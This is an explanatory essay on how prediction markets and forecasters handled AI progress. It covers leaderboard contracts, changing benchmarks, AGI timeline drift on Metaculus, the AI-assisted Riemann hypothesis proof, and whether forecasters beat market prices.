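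Some traders may not have understood the contracts they were buying. A summary on Polymarket's page attributed Anthropic's lead in the adjusted contract partly to "style adherence" and well-formatted reasoning, although style control is meant to remove the benefit of formatting. In mid-May, Anthropic's price was slightly lower in the adjusted contract than in the unadjusted one, even though style control had helped Claude models in 2024.

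The prices were recorded too far apart in time to show whether the new wording in spring 2026 moved them. Any justified move would have been about a cent, which would be hard to see even with more frequent records.

Formal disputes over leaderboard contracts seem to be rare, but a case outside AI shows how Kalshi may handle an unclear result. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi froze trading in an ambiguous contract and settled it at the last price, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes. A trader who had backed Yes complained to the federal regulator. If Arena's scores were missing or plainly wrong at 10:00 on the last day, Kalshi could settle the contract the same way, and the last few trades might decide the payout.

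### OpenAI's risk ratings

Forecasts can have the same problem when a company changes its definitions. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities on a scale from low to critical under its Preparedness Framework. In the survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, respondents estimated the probability that each of four ratings would rise by the end of 2025.

| Category | Rise in question | Median forecast | Organisers' position in May 2025 | Final result |
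|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Will be void | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Will be void | Void |

These starting levels come from Epoch AI. The update that Binksmith and colleagues published in May differs on two categories, putting cybersecurity at medium and the chemical-to-nuclear category at low. That looks like a mistake, because the cybersecurity question was about a rise to medium and the chemical-to-nuclear question was about a rise to high.

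In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved, because two OpenAI systems had reached medium under the old rules. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the other two questions would be void.

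They kept to that for persuasion but later resolved the other question as Yes. Epoch AI explained this by going back to the old definition, which classed a model as high-risk if it could help someone with basic training create such a threat. GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

There is a good case for the reversal, because the danger the question asked about had apparently materialised and voiding the question would have hidden that most respondents had thought it unlikely. Many of them had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, which may have been right, but help for beginners was enough on its own. The case against it is that the question asked what OpenAI would report, and by then OpenAI was reporting on a different category with different thresholds. The organisers had also said publicly that the question would not count.

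Including this question raises the average Brier score of the median forecasts on cybersecurity and autonomy from 0.14 to 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. No respondent lost money on the reversal, but on an exchange, anyone who had sold in May because the question was going to be void would have had a serious grievance.

### Benchmarks that changed

Several benchmarks in the same survey changed or were hard to score as planned. OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks, is the clearest case. Since the overhaul of July 2025, its maintainers have also rewritten the instructions for a tenth of the tasks. Another tenth rely on live data from the web, so they can change without anyone editing them. The organisers resolved the question using the new version. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error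 from about 6 points to 13. The correction also moved the best AI from below the human score of 72.4% to just above it, but students had set that score on the old tasks.

The evaluator for FrontierMath changed from OpenAI to Epoch AI. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions, which was a reason to prefer an outside measurement. But nobody who extrapolated from OpenAI's score for o3 could have known how much lower Epoch AI's score would be.

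Correcting a benchmark could raise a model's score without any improvement in the model. Separate analyses suggest that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, are faulty. If the maintainers removed 7% of the problems, and the best model had solved none of them, its score would rise from 80.9% to 87%, almost exactly what the median respondent had forecast.

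Question writers can guard against changes to a benchmark by specifying which version counts. For Cybench, the hacking test, the organisers specified the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper, in case the maintainers changed them later. For RE-Bench, the machine-learning test, they specified the original seven tasks but then accepted a score that covered only five.

That makes the close match between the median forecast of 1.1 and the result of 1.13 less impressive. The estimated highest achievable score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across the seven tasks and averages 1.82. Depending on which two tasks are missing, the average for the other five could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03.

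## Questions about distant milestones: AGI and famous open problems

A question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a famous unsolved problem in mathematics can stay open for decades, while a contract on next month's leading model pays within weeks. The long wait distorts the price. Forecasts of such milestones have also changed a lot. Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for a "weakly general" AI about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and July 2023, then pushed it back by more than two years by March 2026. In November 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, but the proof arrived within days.

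### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract has a probability p of paying $1 in T years, and a trader wants a return of r a year on her money. The most she will pay is about

p / (1 + r)^T

With a 40% chance, a nine-year wait and a required return of 8%, that is 0.40 / 1.08^9, or 20 cents. If the exchange pays interest at a rate i on open positions, as Kalshi does, the contract has to supply only the rest of her return. Her limit rises to about

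p / (1 + r − i)^T

which is 27 cents at an interest rate of 3.5%.

The market price need not be anywhere near these figures, because traders on the No side have to wait too.

| | No interest | 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Most a Yes buyer will pay | 20 cents | 27 cents |
| Most a No buyer will pay | 30 cents | 40 cents |
| Yes prices at which neither will buy | 20 to 70 cents | 27 to 60 cents |

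If a market pays no interest on the money traders have bet, a price of 25 cents or 65 cents could last for years even if every trader knew the chance was 40%, because traders who bet against either price would expect to earn less than 8% a year. Paying interest narrows the range of wrong prices that can last, but doesn't eliminate it.

The cost of waiting matters less when news is sudden, because traders can sell before settlement. Someone who expects a proof next month can treat T as a few weeks. The cost mainly discourages people from correcting a price they expect to stay wrong for a long time.

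Many long-dated contracts pay Yes as soon as the event happens but pay No only at the deadline, which makes unlikely events look more likely than they are. The dataset *kalshi scraper* lists a Kalshi contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026, the best bid was 10 cents and the best offer was 13. A trader certain that Musk will never go could buy No for 90 cents and make 10 cents. Over 73 years, that is a return of 0.14% a year before interest. The contract also ends if Musk dies, but even a 40-year wait would return only 0.26% a year. The 10-cent bid is very weak evidence that the chance is near 10%.

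Play-money markets have the same problem. Manifold's *Does P = NP?* is about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One trader believed the answer was no but did not expect a proof in their lifetime, and called the question "a poor match for prediction markets". Another thought it was worth betting an entire loan of site currency anyway, and cheap loans do make waiting easier.

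Forecasters on Metaculus don't tie up any money, so nobody has to adjust its dates for that. But they have little reason to revise their forecasts promptly, since those may not be scored for decades.

### What would count as AGI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of two AGI questions on Metaculus. It requires "a single unified software system" (wording reproduced in Our World in Data, 2023), so a collection of specialised programs does not count. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admissions exam), and learn to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

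The harder question, described in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, has a tougher Turing test, in which judges have two hours to identify the machine and can send it images and audio. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car and average at least 90% on MMLU, the exam benchmark from Steinhardt's contest. According to an older summary on Longterm Wiki, it must also score at least 75% on every MMLU subject and solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

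Several of these conditions are no longer useful. The best MMLU score was already 86.4% in June 2023, and an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis will easily meet the SAT condition. The remaining conditions mostly test robotics and depend on whether anyone runs a two-hour Turing test or teaches a leading model to play an Atari game from 1984. In the resolution-risk formula, P(counted | event) may therefore be well below 1 for years after a system that most people would call general appears.

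Some people have the opposite worry, that a system could meet the harder conditions without deserving the name AGI. The price in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance of this, but only seven people had traded, and the market's creator will settle it by personal judgement.

The ambiguity also discouraged people from trading. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader bought No because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the market relied on agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

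### The recorded medians

Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) gives the two earliest figures in the table. The rest come from copies of the Metaculus pages, including some kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| When GPT-4o was current | | Mid-2030 |
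| February 2025 | 2026 | |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, both during the 25-year shift. There are no figures from just before and after either release, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

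The record is better for the summer of 2025. The Metaculus median was 2 May 2027 on 18 July, the day before OpenAI announced its Olympiad gold. By 5 September, four weeks after the release of GPT-5, the median was 16 days earlier, while the dates by which forecasters saw a 25% and a 75% chance had both moved slightly later. The 16-day change is hardly a response, because the median had moved by 84 days in the 18 days before the announcement, when the number of forecasters rose by just 18.

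Forecasters may still have taken the news into account. A gold medal in mathematics didn't show that AI could play Montezuma's Revenge, and GPT-5 may have been about as good as they expected.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost six months later, while the median date for AGI moved ten months earlier. Eight months of the AGI shift came after 26 February, when the copy on Longterm Wiki still gave April 2033. News that brings the harder milestone closer should normally bring the easier one closer too. A likely explanation is that forecasters were becoming more confident about AI but less confident that anybody would complete the older list of tests.

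The answers are also inconsistent in other ways. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's question showed a median of 32.8 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding this to October 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the median date for AGI. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, since both distributions have long tails and adding their medians gives too early a date. Different people also answered the two questions, 332 for one and about 1,700 for the other.

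Manifold copied the AGI question, but its forecast is a mean, which a few very late dates can pull upward. The expected date in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 2036.4 in April 2026, compared with 2036.0 in a copy of the page from about a year earlier. The market had 23 traders and a maximum date of 2100, so its forecast shows little more than that nobody had found it worth correcting.

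The latest available Metaculus medians date from 20 March 2026, before the year's major proofs, so it is unknown how far those proofs moved the forecast dates for AGI.

### Predictable drift or real surprises

Forecasts of AGI moved earlier almost everywhere, which is evidence that they drift predictably. If revisions nearly always go the same way, forecasters could have predicted the next one and made it in advance. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates moved earlier in expert surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The Olympiad dates on Metaculus also moved earlier.

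Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal, but the methods are much less independent than they look because the same few events affected all of them. For example, ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. One large surprise can move a dozen forecasts in the same direction, even if none of them was foreseeably wrong.

A proper test of this has to follow the probability of AI by a fixed date, because even a perfect forecaster's median date will drift. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year, and whose median is ten years away, will still have a median ten years away next year if nothing has happened. The median date should get later with every quiet month, so a later median, unlike an earlier one, doesn't always need an explanation.

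In early 2020, the median forecast put weakly general AI 31 years away. Assuming the same chance every year, that implies a probability of about 13% that it would arrive by January 2026. By July 2023, the probability was 50%. If forecasts are efficient, the chance that a probability of 13% ever rises to 50% is at most 0.13 / 0.50, or about one in four. The large shift from 2020 to 2023 therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts drifted predictably, and it could have been a fairly ordinary surprise.

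January 2026 then passed with the question still open. The probability had gone from 13% to 50% to zero, and the squared changes add up to 0.39, compared with an expected 0.11. If anything, this suggests overreaction, though an efficient series could move that much up to 28% of the time. The obsolete conditions also complicate the interpretation, because if an AI of 2025 could have passed every test but nobody ran them, the forecasters of 2023 were right about the technology and wrong only in expecting someone to run the tests.

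The shift to later dates after mid-2025 is mostly due to time passing without a qualifying system appearing. On 30 June 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance by 20 November 2025, 50% by 7 February 2027 and 75% by 4 December 2029. Someone who believed these figures, learned nothing new about AI, and saw no qualifying system by 20 March 2026 would have had to rule out dates that held about 32% of the original probability. If the rest was spread evenly between the quartile dates, the new median would be late November 2028.

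The actual median was 11 April 2028, about seven months earlier than that. Forecasters had probably become slightly more optimistic about AI over those nine months, so it would be misleading to read the 14-month delay in their median as growing pessimism. The calculation is rough, because the probability may not have been spread evenly and some forecasters never updated their answers.

The harder question's median date did move later by more than the time that had passed. It was at most about six years away when GPT-4o was current and more than seven years away in October 2025. Together, the medians look more like the result of a large surprise before mid-2023, followed by hesitation among forecasters, than of a steady, predictable shift towards earlier dates.

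### The Riemann hypothesis before the proof

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a second, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems.

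The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of the seven. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

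These are the recorded forecasts.

| Question | When recorded | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: AI writes a proof by the end of 2025 | Before 2026 | 1% |
| Manifold: OpenAI has the first proof before 2027 | December 2025 | 5% |
| Manifold: any proof by 2028 | Late 2025 or early 2026 | 14% and 25% |
| Manifold: AI settles it before 2035 | June 2026 | 42% |
| Metaculus: date of resolution | July 2026 | 2040s |
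| Metaculus: date of resolution | Days before 20 November 2026 | 2035 |

The 42% comes from Coinrithm, a site that collects prices from several markets. Assuming a constant yearly probability, that figure implies about a 3% chance that AI would settle the problem by 20 November. Metaculus forecasters were more sceptical in July, if their median was in the mid-2040s.

Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the proof, so the crowd expected a proof much earlier than at least one leading expert did. But forecasters had strong clues by then. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts dealt with a weaker version of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's own timeline starts with another result that OpenAI announced the same day.

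The Metaculus median did move, by perhaps ten years between July and November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that some of its remaining slowness probably came from people who had not revisited the question. Suppose, for example, that 30% of forecasters had switched to expecting a proof almost at once, while the other 70% still had a median of 2045. If the platform averaged everyone's distribution, the combined median would be about 2035. The Metaculus median could therefore have been a date that no active forecaster believed, produced by averaging updated forecasts with old ones.

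There are no recorded Metaculus figures from September or October, so we can't separate the effect of the Navier–Stokes proof from that of the October release. Mowshowitz doubts that up-to-date forecasts were anywhere near 2026.

In a case Mowshowitz describes, an AI forecast did worse than the crowd. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", but the Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.9% for a window of that length. Claude later recognised that its largest mistake was failing to consider why someone would ask the question. People seldom ask about the next 40 days of a problem that has been open for more than 150 years unless something has happened.

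### A proof that some contracts may not recognise

Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* divided the outcome by who found a proof. One copy of the page shows "no proof" at 86%, with 20 traders. Another shows it at 75% with only 16 traders, so it may well show an earlier price. In both, traders thought collaboration between people and AI was the most likely route to a proof, at 8% and 20% respectively, and gave an AI working alone just 3%. Alpöge describes guiding Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him, which fits the collaboration option best.

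Even so, that option might not pay, because the rules require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. Häggström says Claude's written explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which no journal could print or referee in the ordinary way. Someone will probably find a much shorter version, as Alpöge expects, but a journal would have to review and publish it before the deadline.

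Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* had the opposite problem for traders who foresaw rapid progress. Anthropic, not OpenAI, helped to prove the hypothesis before 2027. A trader who bought YES at 5% in December 2025 because AI was improving faster than people realised was right about the pace of progress but will still lose, because the first public proof decides the outcome.

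Contracts that depend on the Clay Institute may take the longest to resolve. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, on which 178 people traded, relied on the institute to decide whether a proof was valid. The institute requires a proof to be published and then scrutinized for at least two years. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on 3 December that nobody had yet received an award for the AI-assisted solutions. A low price for a contract on the award of a prize could therefore be justified long after the mathematics is settled.

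### Whether one proof moved other prices

The clearest response came in Kalshi's contracts on P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noted that the price of a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week. The rise can't be attributed to the Riemann proof alone, because other mathematical news came out that week, including a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the proof.

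The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP have little mathematics in common, but a proof of one is evidence about AI's ability, which also affects the chance of solving the other. Raising the probability that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 from 5% to 50% moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so a Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP was going to be solved by then as if it wasn't. This is not absurd for such an unexpected event. For example, the chance of a Riemann proof that autumn might have been 10% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. With a 5% chance of the first case, that gives about 1% overall, close to what Metaculus implied for a 40-day window.

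Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but also says the price should have been above 5% beforehand. The second point seems right, because OpenAI had solved one Millennium problem in September, and Palazzolo reported later that month in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that a second was near. If the correct price in mid-November was already 20%, the proof only had to be four times as likely if the question would resolve yes as if it would resolve no to justify 50%. Much of the tenfold rise may have been a late response to events in September and October.

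Kalshi's prices for different deadlines were hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution by the end of 2026, which was 37 days away, and a little over 50% before 2028. If the chance per day stayed the same, 16% by the end of 2026 would imply 85% before 2028, while 50% before 2028 would imply only 6% by the end of 2026. Traders may have suspected that a laboratory already had a proof and was checking it. That suspicion would have been reasonable, since Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before he announced anything.

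Mowshowitz thought the 16% too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low to make sense. Having to wait for a payout explains little of this, because a Yes contract with a 2035 deadline can pay as soon as someone settles the problem. That contract is worth at least as much as the 2028 one, and should cost more if there is any real chance of a proof between the two deadlines. A likelier reason is that news had drawn traders to the contracts with the nearest deadlines, while the later ones got less attention. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and prediction markets for a living, had not known the contracts existed until McKenzie mentioned them.

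Play-money traders had allowed for a link between problems earlier. Manifold's *Will the first valid proofs of the Collatz Conjecture* was a market on whether proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about a simple rule for whole numbers, would arrive within 12 months of each other. Its price was 45%, whereas the chance would be about 8% if the two dates were unrelated and equally likely to fall anywhere in the 25 years before 2050. The 12 traders evidently expected one cause, presumably AI, to settle both. Since 20 November, the contract has depended on whether the first Collatz proof comes within a year of the Riemann proof, but no later price is on record.

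The only Manifold evidence on P versus NP itself is a single order from May 2026, in which a trader offered to buy Yes at 34% on *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050*. Six months later, Kalshi's traders gave a higher chance to a resolution by a deadline 22 years earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Manifold question also requires AI to be responsible for the first resolution.

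Other questions were poorly suited to showing the wave's effect. Metaculus' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) had a median of 2047 in February 2025, but it closed to new forecasts that July, so its forecast could not reflect anything that happened in 2026.

Metaculus asks when an AI system, operating independently, will solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems or determine that one is undecidable. In December 2024, the median forecast was January 2037, with a 25% chance of a date before 2030, based on ten forecasters. A month later, with 14 forecasters, the median was December 2033 and the chance of a date before 2030 was 39%. OpenAI announced o3 either between the two forecasts or at about the time of the first, but the four new forecasters could have produced the whole change. By July 2025, the median was back to July 2036 and the chance of a date before 2030 was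 28%.

That 28% was a reasonable forecast at the time. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had been 0.8% for a solution before July 2025, and none came by then. But the longer question covered all dates before 2030 together, so someone who expected a solution in 2026 could not specify the year. The Navier–Stokes proof may not qualify under that question. Daily Baltic reports that several mathematicians coordinated the roughly 10,000 agents that worked on it for 88 hours, without contributing expertise in the subject. Metaculus' administrators would have to decide whether those agents were "operating independently", and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

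There is no record of a market price for Navier–Stokes just before its solution, or of real-money prices for the Riemann hypothesis. There is also no record of how quickly any of these markets reacted, except that Kalshi's P versus NP price rose tenfold in one week.

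## Using market prices in a forecast

A market price can still inform a forecast made just after a surprise, but only if the forecaster first works out what the price measures and how much money supports it. The forecaster can also compare it with other forecasts, such as those from trend extrapolations, expert panels, published scenarios and AI forecasting systems.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the record on a benchmark called Granite was 31% until a laboratory announced a score of 58% on 25 February. A contract pays $1 if any AI system reaches 70% by 31 December. On 1 March its price is 64 cents, up from 22 a week earlier.

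The resolution criteria are the first thing to check. If the contract counts only scores measured by the benchmark's maintainer, with one answer per problem and a spending limit of $50 per problem, the laboratory's score doesn't count, because the laboratory tested its own model with no spending limit. The maintainer measured 49% under the contract's rules, so AI systems are 21 points short of the threshold, rather than the 12 points implied by the laboratory's score.

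The forecaster next estimates the resolution risk. Suppose she wants to know whether a model capable of scoring 70% will exist by December. The maintainer might not test such a model in time, or it might cost too much to run, so she puts the chance that the contract pays if the model exists at 85%. She also allows a 5% chance that it pays if no such model exists, perhaps because the maintainer removes faulty problems and scores rise. At a price of 64 cents, the resolution-risk formula gives a probability of (0.64 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or about 74%, that the model will exist. This result depends heavily on her guess of 85%, and a guess of 75% would raise it to 84%.

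The next thing to check is the depth of the market. The 64 cents is the midpoint between a best bid of 60 and a best offer of 68. If buyers want only 500 contracts at 60 cents and the next bid is 45, a trader who thinks the right price is 50 could sell 500 contracts at 60 and expect to make $50, less a $6 fee at Polymarket's rate. That hardly pays for an hour of research, so a ten-cent error could easily last. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models $10,000 each to trade on real exchanges. They report that bid and offer prices are often two to five cents apart and that many orders failed because nobody would take the other side, even though no model could put more than $1,500 into one market.

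A ten-month wait for payout matters little. If traders want a return of 8% a year and earn no interest, the discount formula implies that no one would trade at the current bid or offer as long as everyone's probability was between 57% and 73%. With a correction for resolution risk, the range is 65% to 84%.

Related contracts provide a check on the price.

| Contract on Granite | Price | Last trade |
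|---|---|---|
| At least 60% by December | 88 cents | Today |
| At least 70% by December | 64 cents | Today |
| At least 80% by December | 12 cents | 20 February |
| At least 70% by June | 35 cents | Today |

The December prices imply a 52% chance of a score between 70% and 80%, but only a 12% chance of anything higher. Such a narrow peak is suspicious, and it arises because nobody has traded the 80% contract since the announcement (see the last column). The June price looks reasonable, because if the chance of reaching 70% is the same every month, a 64% chance over ten months implies a 34% chance over four.

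Finally, the forecaster should consider what insiders may know. The laboratory's staff knew its score before 25 February, and the maintainer's staff may know results they have not published. If the price had already risen from 22 to 35 cents before the announcement, the later rise to 64 would understate the effect of the news. Insider buying is no reason for her to raise her estimate further, since the price already reflects it. A price that has not moved is only weak evidence that no better model exists, because employees who know of one can lose their jobs for trading on it.

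She now has a market estimate of 74%. Suppose her own extrapolation gives 55%. One way to combine them is

logit(final) = w × logit(market) + (1 − w) × logit(own)

where w is the weight on the market. With w at 0.7 the result is 69%, and with w at 0.3 it is 61%. The right weight depends on how often forecasters improve on market prices.

### How often forecasters beat the price

In ordinary conditions, market prices deserve a lot of weight in a forecast. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The platforms' probabilities were well calibrated overall, but the study also found systematic errors in some very important areas.

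The largest head-to-head test comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which AI systems answer questions about future events. Half of the questions come from markets and forecasting platforms, and the organisers tell entrants the current price or crowd forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 of these forecasts. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

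That comparison is slightly unfair to entrants, because it uses a price ten days newer than the one they saw. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. The contest's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, compared with 50 for answering 50% every time. With the price, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it.

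An AI system from the company Cassi and the median forecast of 39 superforecasters both came close to beating the market. The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 market questions, against the market's 0.100. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, but half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%. Improving on an uncertain price after a surprise may therefore be easier than the contest suggests.

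AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

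Metaculus avoids it by giving professionals and bots the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question, meaning they gave roughly 18% less probability to what happened. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

Trading results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ran six AI models with real money, and the models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi in 57 days. On Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, they lost an average of about 1% in a month, but that average includes a model that never traded. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepts reports from founders of AI forecasting companies that their systems have made large trading profits. Those systems have specialised research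 software that the six models lacked, but founders also have more reason to publicise profits than losses.

One striking result against AI forecasters seems to be partly a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions and found that when GPT-5.2 gave a figure over 90%, the event happened only 34% of the time. The prompt asked for the probability of Yes, but GPT-5.2 must usually have given its confidence in its own yes-or-no answer. Most outcomes were No and 65% of its answers were right, yet it gave a figure below 50% only once. If the figures are read as confidence in its answers, it was right 72% of the time when over 90% confident, which is still overconfident but much less so.

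None of these tests looks separately at questions about AI, on which skilled forecasters have done unusually badly. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September.

Metaculus' standard prompt for its own bots includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is good for most questions but bad just after a regime change.

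### Which forecasts adapt fastest

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can use a new result as soon as it appears, but must still decide whether the trend has changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. In January 2026 the record was just under five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours by December.

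Small changes in the assumed trend have large effects on a forecast. If task length starts at five hours, it reaches 23 hours in a year if it doubles every 5.5 months, and 40 hours if it doubles every four. In April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their median estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress followed the new trend. A halfway figure is reasonable as an average but can mislead on a threshold contract. If the old trend leads to a score of 20%, the new one leads to 60%, and each is equally likely, the average is 40%. But the chance of passing 50% is about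 one in two, and a forecaster who thinks only of the average will call it unlikely.

Todd also treated benchmark points as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer instead of the score helps correct for this. If a score rises from 5% to 20% in one year, adding another 15 points the next year gives 35%, while multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives 54%.

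Expert panels respond more slowly because they forecast in rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Todd joined in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath record of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

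Manifold's traders also underestimated FrontierMath scores, but by less than the panel did. In October 2025 they gave a 43% chance to a score of at least 35% by that December, a year before the panel's deadline. Newer information may have helped them.

The panel's fifth round, published in February 2026, also became outdated quickly. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Several systems had matched them by July 2026.

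Scenario models combine many forecasts into one account that their authors can later grade. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI progress in detail through 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario puts 12 months away would take about 18 months.

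The 65% depends on how the authors combined their predictions. Counting each one separately gives an average of 75%, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. On METR's task lengths, progress was slightly ahead of the scenario when compared with a curve from the authors' model, but a third slower when compared with the chart they originally published, which contained an error.

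Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have revised their forecasts quickly. In August, the most optimistic of them put the chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029 at 50%. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of the forecasters expected AI to be able to replace those researchers in 2027.

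| Forecast | Surprise | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Mathematical proofs, November 2026 | P versus NP price rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week |
| Scenario authors | METR's estimate for Anthropic, November 2026 | New forecast after five days |
| Trend extrapolation | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | New forecast after four weeks |
| Expert panel | Any | Next survey round |

These are single cases, so they show only that markets and small teams can adapt within days, while a panel has to wait. An AI forecasting system can produce a new forecast within minutes, but there is no comparable record of how far such forecasts moved after a break in trend.

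Quick updates aren't necessarily accurate. The scenario's authors pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026 and again in November. Each revision may have been justified, but someone who followed all of them would have changed plans several times.

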